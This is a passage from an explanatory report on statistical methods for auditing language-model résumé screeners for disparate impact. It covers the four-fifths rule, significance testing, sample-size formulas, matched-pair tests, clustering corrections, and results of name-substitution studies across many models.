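IPMA-HR, an association of public-sector personnel managers, gives the example of an employer that lays off 20% of its older workers and 10% of its younger ones. The ratio of retention rates is 0.80/0.90, or about 0.89, which passes the four-fifths rule. The ratio of the younger workers' layoff rate to the older workers' is 0.50, which makes the employer appear to have a serious problem.

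An auditor of a language model faces the same choice when defining the favourable decision. A model that flags weak applications for removal and a model that shortlists strong ones could treat the same people identically. The auditor should choose the definition before seeing any results, and report both selection rates along with the ratio so that readers can calculate the ratio under the other definition.

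A low selection rate makes the ratio between two groups' rates less precise but the percentage-point gap more precise. Raghavan and Kim point out that a significance test can detect a given gap with less data when the rates are near 0% or 100%, because they then vary less from sample to sample. For example, rates of 0.1% and 5.1% are easier to tell apart than rates of 50% and 55%.

### Simulations of hiring

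Personnel psychologists have studied the rule in more realistic settings than two equal groups and a yes-or-no decision. Roth and colleagues simulated employers who screen applicants in two stages, such as a test followed by an interview, with pools of 200, 400 or 2,000 applicants. They drew both groups' scores from identical distributions, so every ratio below four-fifths was a false alarm.

With 200 applicants, 12% of them from the minority group, the rule gave false alarms 10% to 35% of the time when employers selected 10% or 30% of candidates. That pool has only 24 minority applicants, so one or two decisions can change the result. The formula gives a similar rate, about 25%, for a single screen that selects 30% of the same pool. Roth and colleagues considered the problem especially serious for pools of 200 to 400 applicants with fewer than 50 hires.

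The second study used score differences between groups like those measured in real applicants. Employers who used a cognitive ability test followed by a structured interview failed the rule about 75% of the time. Because the groups' scores really did differ, these failures were not false alarms in the same sense.

De Corte and Lievens calculated the exact distribution of the ratio of selection rates instead of simulating it. In their main example, 240 majority and 60 minority applicants compete for 30 places, and the school ranks them by a test score. If the groups' true score distributions are identical, there is a 24% chance that the minority group's selection rate falls below four-fifths of the majority's, and a 23% chance of the reverse. A neutral test therefore violates the rule for one group or the other in nearly half of selections.

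Their results for large samples are more reassuring. With 4,000 majority applicants, 1,000 minority applicants, 750 places and a true score gap of 0.4 standard deviations, about 90% of the ratios fall between 0.43 and 0.61. The ratio still varies a good deal, but in nearly every sample it is below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8.

### Requiring statistical significance as well

Roth and colleagues suggest running a significance test when the ratio falls below 0.8. In their simulations with no true group differences, this eliminated many of the false alarms. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* takes this approach, counting adverse impact only when the ratio is below 0.8 and the gap is at least 1.96 standard errors. This criterion is narrower than the EEOC's guidelines, which can also treat a ratio above 0.8 as adverse impact.

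Roth and colleagues also describe a simpler safeguard, the "N of 1" rule. The auditor moves one selection from the group with the higher selection rate to the other group and checks whether the ratio is still below four-fifths. The next table compares both safeguards for audits with 50 applications per group, again using normal approximations.

| Condition for failing the model | False alarms when both true rates are 50% | Misses when the true rates are 50% and 35% |
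|---|---|---|
| Ratio below 0.8 | 26% | 29% |
| Ratio below 0.8 even after moving one selection | 13% | 44% |
| Ratio below 0.8 and a significant gap at the 5% level | 5% | 67% |

Adding the significance test removes most of the false alarms, but the audit then misses two-thirds of models with a true ratio of 0.70. At this sample size, the four-fifths rule adds almost nothing to the test, because a gap has to be about 20 percentage points to be significant, and almost any gap that large also gives a ratio below 0.8. In very large samples, even tiny gaps are significant, so the result depends on the ratio.

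De Corte and Lievens's example shows the same trade-off without relying on approximations. The school fails the four-fifths rule if it admits four or fewer of the 60 minority applicants, but it fails a one-sided Fisher's exact test at the 5% level only if it admits two or fewer. The true ratios in this table are approximate values for an unlimited applicant pool.

| True gap in average scores | Approximate true ratio | Fails the four-fifths rule | Fails both tests |
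|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 24% | 4% |
| 0.2 standard deviations | 0.70 | 53% | 15% |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 0.39 | 89% | 50% |
| 1 standard deviation | 0.12 | over 99% | 94% |

Even when the minority group's true chance of admission is 39% of the majority's, the combined test passes the school about half the time.

In some samples, the combined test can't detect a disparity even when no minority applicants are selected. Suppose 50 of an employer's 500 applicants belong to a minority group, and the employer selects 25 people, none of them from that group. The impact ratio is zero, but a random draw would also leave out all 50 about 7% of the time, so Fisher's test at the 5% level finds no significant disparity. De Corte and Lievens found many such cases among small pools with low selection rates.

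Collins and Morris (2008), in *Testing for adverse impact when sample size is small*, compared several alternative tests and concluded that significance testing had limited value in small samples because its power was low. Cascio and Aguinis (2001), in *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, warned against reading a non-significant result as evidence that selection rates are equal. An auditor of a language model can usually address low power by testing more applications, which is far easier than finding more human applicants.

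Rules that combine the two tests also leave a gap in the evidence. In 2020 the Labor Department's Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP), which oversees federal contractors, set out guidelines for testing first for statistical significance and then using the ratio and the percentage-point gap to judge practical significance. A ratio between 0.7 and 0.8 made a finding of discrimination "likely", and a lower one made it "very likely". *Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* points out that such a significance test checks only whether the rates are equal. A defendant could accept that they differ and still argue that the ratio fell below 0.8 by chance.

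A confidence interval answers that objection because it gives the range of ratios that fit the data. Morris and Lobsenz compared a test based on the logarithm of the ratio with the usual test of the difference in rates, and found that both had low power at the 5% level. They mainly recommended reporting the ratio with a confidence interval. The interval for the employer in the opening example, 0.55 to 1.04, extends well to either side of 0.8, so the audit can't settle whether the true ratio passes or fails.

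Courts, however, have to decide cases even when the evidence is inconclusive, and in civil cases they usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. *Evaluating the adverse impact ratio and its associated uncertainty* (2025) therefore proposes a Bayesian method, which combines the data with a starting assumption to produce a probability for each possible value of the ratio. If we start by treating all values of the log ratio as equally likely, the opening example gives about a 62% probability that the true ratio is below 0.8. That would favour the plaintiff, even though the gap is not statistically significant.

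When the sample is small, the answer depends heavily on the starting assumption. If we instead assume that the true ratio is probably close to 1, and give that assumption as much weight as the 200 applications, the probability drops to about 23%. The study therefore tests assumptions that lean towards each side. An auditor who uses the method should do the same, and should be wary of any verdict that changes with the assumption.

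## How many applications does an audit need?

An auditor can avoid most of these small-sample problems by working out before testing how many applications the audit needs. The calculation requires choosing the size of disparity the audit should detect and how often it should detect it. Auditors usually choose 80% power with a two-sided test at the 5% level. Such an audit detects a disparity of the chosen size four times in five, and reports a difference between groups the model treats identically one time in twenty.

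### Two independent groups

When the two groups consist of different applications, the number needed from each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true selection rates. This is the general formula in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, with p(1 − p) as the variance of a yes-or-no decision. An observed gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant. If the true gap were exactly that large, about half of all audits would fall short by chance, so the formula adds another 0.84 standard errors to bring the success rate up to 80%.

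An audit needs about 385 applications per group to distinguish a 50% selection rate from a 40% one, but about 3,200 to distinguish 10% from 8%, although the impact ratio is 0.8 in both cases. The second gap is a fifth as wide, which alone would multiply the sample by 25. But decisions at the lower rates have about a third of the variance, so the sample grows about eightfold. *Statistical primer* uses a version of the formula with the average of the two rates in one term, which gives nearly the same sample sizes, 388 and 3,213.

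Both groups need to be large. If group B has fewer than about 190 applications, an audit can't detect a difference between rates of 50% and 40% with 80% power, no matter how many applications it has from group A. Comparing more groups also requires more applications. With six groups, comparing the highest rate with the lowest requires a stricter cut-off of 2.85 standard errors, which raises the number of applications needed per group from 385 to about 670.

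### Three different aims

An auditor may want to establish any of three things: that the rates differ, that the ratio is below 0.8, or that it is above 0.8. The last two call for a one-sided test on the logarithm of the ratio:

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × [(1 − p₁)/p₁ + (1 − p₂)/p₂] / [ln(true ratio / 0.8)]²

The denominator now measures how far the true ratio is from 0.8, instead of how far apart the rates are. The table gives the approximate number of applications needed per group for 80% power, using a two-sided 5% test for a difference and one-sided 5% tests for the other aims.

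| What the audit should show | True ratio | Higher rate is 50% | Higher rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rates differ | 0.8 | 385 | 3,200 |
| The rates differ | 0.7 | 170 | 1,350 |
| The ratio is below 0.8 | 0.7 | 990 | 7,700 |
| The ratio is above 0.8 | 0.9 | 990 | 8,500 |
| The ratio is above 0.8 | 1.0 | 250 | 2,240 |

If the true ratio between the two groups' rates is 0.7 and the higher rate is 50%, 170 applications per group will usually reveal a difference. Showing that the ratio is below four-fifths takes nearly six times as many. Showing that it is above four-fifths takes 250 per group if the model treats the groups equally, but about 990 if the true ratio is 0.9, which is much closer to the threshold.

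The 250 and 2,240 figures apply when the auditor checks one named group. To show that neither group's rate is below four-fifths of the other's, the auditor has to pass the test in both directions, which raises the figures to about 340 and 3,100. Auditors can plan such audits with standard software. SAS's *The POWER Procedure*, for example, lets the user test against a ratio of 0.8 instead of the usual 1.

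### Why "no significant difference" is not a pass

Suppose a vendor tests a model on 30 applications per group, and the model selects 15 from group A and 12 from group B. The difference is far from significant. The 95% confidence interval for the impact ratio runs from 0.45 to 1.41, so the true ratio could be far below 0.8 or well above 1.

A vendor who reports "no significant difference" as a pass benefits from running a small audit, which is cheaper and more likely to miss a real difference. If the true rates are 50% and 35%, an audit with 30 applications per group finds no significant difference about 78% of the time, compared with about 20% for an audit with 170 per group.

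Requiring evidence that the ratio is above 0.8 reverses this incentive. The model passes only if the lower end of a confidence interval (90% for a one-sided 5% test) is above 0.8. Small audits have wide intervals, so a vendor with a fair model has a reason to test more applications.

An auditor who finds no significant disparity should at least report the minimum detectable effect, the smallest disparity the audit had an 80% chance of detecting. For the employer in the opening example, with 100 applicants per group and a 50% rate in group A, this is a gap of about 19 percentage points, or a ratio of about 0.62. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI code editing, reports minimum detectable effects because power calculated from the observed result adds no information beyond the p-value.

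Some subgroups are so small that an audit would report "no significant difference" even if every member were rejected, as in the earlier example of an employer that selected none of its 50 minority applicants. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calls this range of sizes the "no-power" zone and maps it for subgroups in the Adult and COMPAS data sets.

### Matched pairs and McNemar's test

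A name-substitution audit with matched pairs usually needs far fewer applications. The standard test for such pairs is McNemar's. If b pairs get a yes only under the first name and c pairs get a yes only under the second, the test divides the difference by its standard deviation when the name has no effect:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Only the discordant pairs enter the formula. The earlier calculation of a 14-standard-deviation lead for White names in GPT-3.5-turbo's answers was McNemar's test.

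The sample size depends on the share of discordant pairs, D, and the gap between the two selection rates, d. The formula in Stata's *power pairedproportions*, a software manual entry that credits it to Connor (1987), is

n = [1.96√D + 0.84√(D − d²)]² / d²

In the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues, about 5.8% of GPT-3.5-turbo's pairs were discordant and the gap was about 2.1 percentage points. Detecting a gap that size takes about 1,000 matched pairs, or about 2,000 calls to the model. At the model's yes rate of about 91%, an unmatched audit would need about 2,900 applications per group, or about 5,800 calls, to detect the same gap.

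Matched pairs require fewer applications because the two answers in a pair are correlated, at about 0.65 here. In a Stata example with 100 pairs and selection rates of 53% and 43%, power is 35% if the correlation within pairs is 0.2 and 87% if it is 0.8. A language model's answers to nearly identical text should usually have a correlation towards the upper end of that range, so matching is especially useful for testing these models.

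Matching also helps an auditor show that the ratio is above 0.8. If both true rates are 10% and 5.8% of pairs are discordant, this takes about 720 pairs, compared with 2,240 applications per group without matching. The result would still not show that the model has no disparate impact on real applicants.

Planning is hard mainly because the auditor doesn't know D in advance. Among the fourteen models that Gao and colleagues tested, the share of discordant pairs ranged from 2.3% to 15.2%. Detecting a one-point gap would take about 1,800 pairs at the low end of that range and about 11,900 at the high end. A pilot helps, but a small one gives only a rough estimate of D. If 6 of 100 pilot pairs are discordant, the true share could plausibly be from 3% to 12%, so planning for a share near the upper end is safer.

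Published sample-size formulas for McNemar's test also differ, mainly in the variance they assume when there is a real effect, according to *Power and sample size evaluation for the mcnemar test*. This matters little for name audits, where the gap is usually small. In the GPT-3.5-turbo example, changing the variance assumption changes the required sample size by less than 1%.

The choice of test matters more when there are few discordant pairs. Suppose an audit finds eight, seven of which favour the White name. The plain McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.034. With a continuity correction, which subtracts one from the difference between b and c, it gives 0.077. An exact test gives 0.070, and a less cautious version of it, the mid-p test, gives 0.039. The result is therefore significant at the 5% level under the plain and mid-p tests but not under the other two. *The McNemar test for binary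 matched-pairs data* found that the corrected and exact conditional tests had considerably less power than the plain and mid-p tests. Gao and colleagues used the correction, which makes almost no difference with 1,396 discordant pairs. An auditor with only a few dozen discordant pairs should choose the test before seeing the results.

### Repeated calls are not new applications

An auditor can also get more decisions by resending the same applications. Suppose a model evaluates each of 30 résumés 20 times, producing 600 decisions. If the auditor treats these as decisions on 600 independent applications, the standard error will be far too small, because a résumé that gets a yes on the first call will probably get one on the next.

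The correction is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. It is the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an estimate. For m calls per résumé it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

where r is the intraclass correlation, the share of all the variation in decisions that lies between résumés. At r = 0, every call is as good as a new résumé. At r = 1, the model always gives the same answer to the same résumé, and repeated calls add nothing.

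If r is 0.9, the design effect for 20 calls is 1 + 19 × 0.9, or 18.1. The 600 decisions then carry about as much information as 600/18.1, or 33, independent ones. More calls per résumé would barely help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 30/0.9, which is also about 33. A correlation of 0.9 arises, for example, if half of the résumés get a yes on 97.5% of calls and the other half on 2.5%.

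Correlations that high do occur. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) collected 52,500 judgments from seven open-weight models, which judged whether answers to reasoning questions were correct, ten times per answer at a temperature of 0.7. On the half of the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation among repeated judgments of the same answer was between 0.50 and 0.93 for every model and prompt. Ten calls therefore gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Across all their settings, assuming independence would typically have made the standard error 2.7 times too small.

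The correlation r can be much lower for judging answers than for screening résumés, so an auditor should measure it rather than use a value from résumé screening. *Who Gets Named* (2026) examined when language models name particular individuals in their answers, using 120 prompts with 20 answers each, five from each of four models. The correlation was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers were worth about 407 independent ones. Differences between the models probably lowered the correlation.

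### When repeats help

For matched pairs, the correlation that matters is between the *differences* within pairs, as *Code-Anchored Review Feedback* explains for its own paired design. A strong résumé may get a yes under both names on every call, and a weak one may always get a no. Both contribute only differences of zero, so the large gap in their quality doesn't affect the comparison between names. If differences from the same résumé had a correlation of only 0.1, 20 pairs of calls on each of 30 résumés would be worth about 207 independent pairs.

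Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of language models on tests with right and wrong answers and found that repeating each question can make much smaller differences detectable in paired comparisons. In most of these comparisons, the variation between repeated answers to the same question was larger than the variation between questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models with about 50% accuracy would have to differ by 11 percentage points for a significant result in an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem. Pairing the answers and averaging over many attempts reduced this to between 2 and 4 points.

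These figures are thresholds for significance, so an audit would detect a true gap of that size only about half the time. For 80% power, the figures rise to about 15 points and 3 to 6 points. Wang compared different models on the same question, whereas a name audit compares two versions of an application on the same model. The same reasoning applies, but the size of the benefit may differ.

Even in a matched audit, a new résumé is at least as useful as another call on an old one. With N résumés and R pairs of calls for each, the variance of the estimated gap is

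(variance between résumés)/N + (variance between calls)/(N × R)

If the total number of calls is fixed, N × R is constant, so the second term stays the same however the auditor divides the calls between new résumés and repeats. The first term is smallest when every pair of calls uses a new résumé. Repeats therefore make sense mainly when suitable résumés are scarce or when the auditor wants to measure the variation between calls.

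Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, tested this trade-off on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models. One strategy asked each question three times with the same prompt. Another used a small pilot to decide whether to allocate further calls to questions, prompt wordings or repeats. On the same budget, the first strategy's errors were 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as the second's. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, so the second strategy prioritised new questions until they ran out, and then new wordings.

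This is consistent with Wang. Messing was estimating accuracy scores, where differences in question difficulty add a lot of variance, while Wang was comparing models on the same questions, which cancels out much of that variance. Messing also warns that adding questions can't reduce error from the choice of prompt. An auditor who sends 10,000 applications with one prompt may get a very narrow interval for that prompt, but it won't cover the results that other reasonable wordings would give.

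### Names and job postings

Names need the same correction as repeated calls. Suppose an audit uses ten names for each group, with 200 applications under each name. If the model treats the names within a group slightly differently, so that r is 0.02, the design effect is nearly 5, because even a small correlation matters when so many applications share a name. The 2,000 applications per group then provide about as much information as 400 independent ones, and adding more under the same ten names could never raise that above 500.

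The auditor needs this correction only to draw conclusions about the group in general. An audit of ten names can measure the model's treatment of those names very precisely, but it is weaker evidence about other names that suggest the same race or gender.

Formulas that adjust for clustering tend to understate the error when there are few clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a usual minimum of about 50. With 11 to 20 clusters, tests that should have a 5% false positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12%. An audit with ten names per group has the same problem, so adding names may help more than adding applications.

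Job postings can be clusters too. Gao and colleagues used four pairs of profiles for each of 6,006 postings, and calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole postings. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the interval was 1.82 to 2.43 percentage points. It would have been about as wide if all 24,024 pairs had been independent, so clustering by posting had almost no effect on precision. This makes sense, since both profiles in a pair were for the same posting and there were only four pairs per posting. But resampling postings doesn't account for clustering by name.

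### Error bars for small audits

All of these formulas assume that estimates follow a normal distribution, which works well for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against relying on this assumption in model evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points. They simulated thousands of small evaluations with known true scores. The usual 95% interval contained the true score only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with smaller samples.

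The problem is most obvious when a model selects nobody from a group. If it rejects all 20 applications, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies certainty that the model would never select anyone from that group. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from 0% to 16%. A Bayesian interval that starts by treating every selection rate as equally likely also reaches about 16%.

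Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of these for a single rate, and Bayesian methods for comparing two. In their simulations of small clustered samples, only a Bayesian model that accounted for the clusters gave accurate intervals. The simulations somewhat favoured the Bayesian methods because they drew the true scores from the distribution those methods assumed. When the researchers changed that distribution, the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the usual ones.

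For a small audit, the sample sizes in this section are better treated as minimums. An auditor can check a plan by simulating many audits with the expected selection rates and discordance, running the chosen test on each, and counting how often it detects the disparity.

### Cheaper sampling

Auditors can also reduce the number of calls by choosing which inputs to test. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for this called BAFA. It trains small stand-in models to match the audited model's answers so far, one with the largest disparity between groups that those answers allow and another with the smallest. BAFA then queries the audited model on the inputs where the two stand-ins disagree most, because those answers should narrow the range of possible disparities fastest.

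BAFA needed 144 queries on average to estimate the disparity to within 0.02 on a hate-speech classifier that the researchers had deliberately biased. Ordinary stratified sampling, which draws at random within each group, needed 5,956. On OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which inferred people's occupations from short biographies, BAFA needed 340 queries and stratified sampling needed 1,748. The difference was much smaller with a target error of 0.05, where BAFA needed 148 queries and stratified sampling needed 212.

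The GPT-4.1-mini result is more relevant to hiring, but its fivefold saving in queries is less impressive than it sounds. The true disparity was only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an error of 0.02 could be as large as the disparity. The researchers also counted queries until the average error across 20 runs fell below the target, which they could do because they knew the true disparity. An auditor would have to rely on BAFA's own range, and Hartmann and colleagues caution that it carries no guarantee when the stand-ins differ greatly from the audited model.

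BAFA also measured how well the model ranked correct cases above incorrect ones in each group, rather than selection rates. This requires knowing the correct answer for every input, which is rarely available for a résumé screener. Hartmann and colleagues expect the approach to work for other measures, including gaps at a fixed cut-off, but they haven't tested it on impact ratios. Retraining the stand-ins after each batch also takes substantial computing power, which could cancel out the savings when calls to the audited model are cheap.

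## What have name-substitution studies of AI hiring found?

In most recent audits, models treat candidates slightly differently depending on their names, and the gaps favour women and Black applicants more often than men and White applicants. The gaps range from almost nothing to more than ten percentage points, and a few studies find them in the opposite direction.

### Fourteen models and one prompt

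Gao and colleagues gave each of fourteen models 24,024 matched pairs of profiles, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively White name. A sample of that size has 80% power to detect gaps of roughly 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points, depending on how often a model's two answers to a pair differed.

The pairs covered 6,006 entry-level US job postings, which the researchers chose to resemble those of the Fortune 500 employers in an earlier field experiment on human recruiters. For each posting, the prompt gave the firm, job title, location and date, then a candidate's education and work history, but no job description. Every model received the same prompt and ran at a temperature of zero. Thirteen of the models also judged 48,048 pairs with one male and one female name from the same racial group.

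The paper doesn't report impact ratios, so those in the table are calculated from its gaps and callback rates, assuming that each rate is the average for the two groups. They are approximate because the paper rounds callback rates to whole percentages. Brackets mark gaps whose 95% confidence interval includes zero.

| Model | Race gap in points, and names favoured | Impact ratio, race | Gender gap in points, and names favoured | Impact ratio, gender |
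|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12, White | 0.98 | 1.92, male | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | (0.14, Black) | 1.00 | (0.11, male) | 1.00 |
| GPT-oss-120b | (0.16, Black) | 0.99 | 0.68, female | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | (0.16, Black) | 1.00 | 0.53, female | 0.99 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | (0.35, Black) | 0.99 | 5.80, female | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37, Black | 0.99 | (0.03, female) | 1.00 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.40, Black | 0.99 | no result | |
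| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61, Black | 0.99 | 1.85, female | 0.97 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.67, Black | 0.99 | 0.18, female | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.70, Black | 0.98 | 0.41, female | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1.04, Black | 0.98 | 2.12, female | 0.95 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 1.04, Black | 0.98 | 0.63, female | 0.99 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.60, Black | 0.98 | 0.67, female | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.01, Black | 0.93 | 0.84, female | 0.98 |

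GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, was the only one that clearly favoured White or male names. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black names and four showed no clear gap. The results for two of the nine, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, are no longer significant after a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter cut-off because fourteen models were tested. Ten of the twelve later models with gender results favoured women.

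Gao and colleagues interpret this as a reversal between generations of models. They suggest that post-training, which shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from raw text, first pushed models past neutrality and then brought them closer to it. OpenAI's models fit this explanation, going from 2.12 points in favour of White names to 0.61 in favour of Black names and then to no clear gap. But a single 2023 model is weak evidence about a generation. Meta's two Llama models came out within months of each other in 2024, and the smaller one had a much larger race gap, so a model's size may affect the gap as well as its age.

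The paper also reports that models favouring Black names tend to favour female names, and presents this as a sign of a common cause. Across the thirteen models with results for both race and gender, the correlation is only about 0.3, and it is roughly zero without GPT-3.5-turbo. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gender gap but no clear race gap, while Llama 3.1 8B had the largest race gap and a small gender gap.

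### Near-certain gaps that pass the four-fifths rule

Llama 3.1 8B favoured the Black name in 2,183 discordant pairs and the White name in 1,460. By McNemar's test, that difference is about 12 standard deviations, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Yet the impact ratio is about 0.93, well above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names, and its result is even less likely to be due to chance, but its impact ratio is about 0.98.

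Claude 3 Haiku's gender result is the only one in the table that fails. Its 5.80-point gap is less than twice Llama's race gap, but it selected only about 25% of candidates, compared with 42% for Llama. If the average selection rate is s and the gap is d, the impact ratio is

(s − d/2) / (s + d/2)

which falls below 0.8 when the gap is more than two-ninths of the average rate. At GPT-3.5-turbo's 91%, a model would need a gap of about 20 points to fail. At 25%, a gap of 5.6 points is enough. Llama's 3-point race gap would fail if the model selected fewer than about 13.5% of candidates and the gap stayed the same, though a stricter model might also have a different gap.

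More data would make Llama's gap even more certain, but it wouldn't move a true ratio of 0.93 below 0.8. A study can show clearly that names had an effect without showing whether the effect is large enough to fail the rule. Claude 3 Haiku's lead for female names is about 39 standard deviations, so there is no real doubt that gender affected its decisions. But the 95% interval for the gap corresponds to impact ratios from about 0.78 to just over 0.80, so even 48,048 pairs aren't quite enough to tell whether the model's true ratio fails.

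Whether GPT-3.5-turbo appears to have a disparate impact also depends on whether the auditor compares rejection rates or selection rates. The model rejected about 10.1% of profiles with Black names and 7.9% of those with White names. The ratio of rejection rates is about 1.27, above the 1.25 rule of thumb in housing cases, but the ratio of selection rates is almost 1.

### Studies of older models

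The best-known result in the other direction comes from a study of embedding models, a different kind of system that turns text into lists of numbers so that software can find the résumés most similar to a job description. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, by Wilson and Caliskan (2024), White-associated names came out ahead in 85% of comparisons, as *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports, and Black men fared worst. The 85% is a share of comparisons, not the share of White applicants selected, so it can't be turned into an impact ratio. The models didn't write answers or make yes-or-no decisions, so the result may not carry over to a chatbot used as a screener.

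Early studies of generative models more often found an advantage for women. In *JobFair* (Wang and Wu, 2024), seven of ten models were significantly biased against men in at least one industry. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested models from 2023 and early 2024, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, on 120 real résumés. The models were 14.46% more likely to hire women than men with the same résumé, an impact ratio of about 0.87. When asked for a salary instead, most of the models offered women slightly less. An auditor could therefore report bias in either direction for the same models and résumés.

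Gerszberg and colleagues measured bias as 1 minus the p-value, so a lower p-value counts as more bias. This score depends on sample size: with roughly 180,000 queries per model, a trivial difference can score close to the maximum, while a large difference in a small audit may score much lower. The hiring rates they report are easier to interpret.

An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100 for twenty entry-level jobs. They randomized each résumé's education, work experience, skills and name instead of using matched sets, so differences in quality should average out across groups.

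Compared with White men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher and White women 0.22 higher, while Black men scored 0.30 lower. An audit that looked only at race would have found a Black disadvantage of only 0.07 points, because the higher scores for Black women offset the lower scores for Black men.

Gaps of less than half a point on a 100-point scale can change who is hired when scores are near a cut-off. An employer that hired everyone who scored at least 80 would hire about 35% of applicants. Black women's chance of being hired would be 1.7 percentage points higher than White men's, White women's would be 1.4 points higher, and Black men's would be 1.4 points lower. If the four groups are the same size, the impact ratio between Black men and Black women is about 0.91, which passes the four-fifths rule.

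The pattern held when An and colleagues replaced their brief instruction with a full job posting, with or without an equal-opportunity statement. They later extended the experiment to five models. All five gave women higher scores, and most gave Black men lower scores than White men, according to their VoxDev article, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025).

### Real applications and changes of prompt

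Invented résumés tend to be simpler and more uniform than real ones. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used messier material from Texas teaching applications, including résumés in many formats and automatically transcribed interviews. The published version of their study, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), still reports that models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates.

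The *Supplemental Material* gives results for eleven models, all released by July 2024. When the researchers changed only the race or gender that an application signalled, hiring rates typically differed by a few percentage points, with the largest gaps at the highest cut-offs. Small gaps also affect the impact ratio most at these cut-offs. For example, GPT-3.5 gave the top score to 23% of the real applicants, and at that rate a gap of about 5 points would fail the four-fifths rule.

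When Gaebler and colleagues compared the real applicants, whose qualifications may have differed, almost all of the eleven models could have raised concerns under the rule at some cut-off. Claude Instant, for example, gave no Black or Hispanic applicant a 5, so its racial impact ratio at a cut-off of 5 was zero.

The researchers tested whether the name effects depended on wording by having GPT-4 translate their prompt into another language and back, producing four new versions. One replaced "teacher" with "educator". They also tried removing the written summary, leaving out the interview, adding an instruction to follow EEOC guidelines, and moving the job from a diverse Texas district to a mostly White one in West Virginia. The gaps changed only slightly more than sampling error would predict.

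These checks are good evidence that the result did not depend on one phrasing of the prompt. They are weaker evidence about language models generally, because the researchers ran them only on GPT-3.5. All the variants also asked for ratings of long, detailed applications, so they don't show what would happen with a short profile and a yes-or-no answer.

The researchers used twenty name pairs for each combination of race and gender, and accounting for differences between names barely changed their estimates. Missing answers were a bigger problem for one model, Mixtral 8x7B, which gave no usable rating about a quarter of the time, and did so 6.3 percentage points more often for Asian applicants than for White ones. An audit that drops these replies compares different sets of applications for the two groups, even though it started with matched sets.

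### Adding details about the employer

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that other changes to a prompt can matter a great deal. They used 111 real résumés for information technology jobs and changed the name and pronouns to signal race and gender. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate, and they averaged their main results across the four.

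With a simple prompt, the gaps were small, below 2 percentage points for the four open models. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, recommended interviews for Black candidates 6 to 9 points more often than for White ones. The gap for Mistral Small 24B, an open model, rose from under 2 points to 11. Descriptions of General Motors and Palantir also produced gaps. All of them favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller.

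Mistral accepted an average of 87% of candidates in the simple setting and 40% in the realistic one. Based on these rates, its estimated impact ratio fell from about 0.98 to about 0.76, so adding the company description turned a pass into a failure, this time against White candidates. The wider gap in acceptance rates explains only part of the drop. If the model had still accepted 87% of candidates, an 11-point gap would have given a ratio of about 0.88, which passes. The ratio also fell because the description made the model more selective.

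When Karvonen and Marks removed the passages about diversity from Meta's page, the gaps stayed about the same size, which suggests that those passages were not the main cause. Having the models write brief reasoning before answering eliminated the racial gap with Meta's description, but the gap returned when the prompt said to accept only candidates in the top 10%.

The researchers then used a separate set of examples to identify patterns of internal activity associated with race and gender in the open models, and shifted those patterns to a neutral midpoint. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every setting. This makes it more likely that the models were responding to race and gender rather than to some incidental feature of the names.

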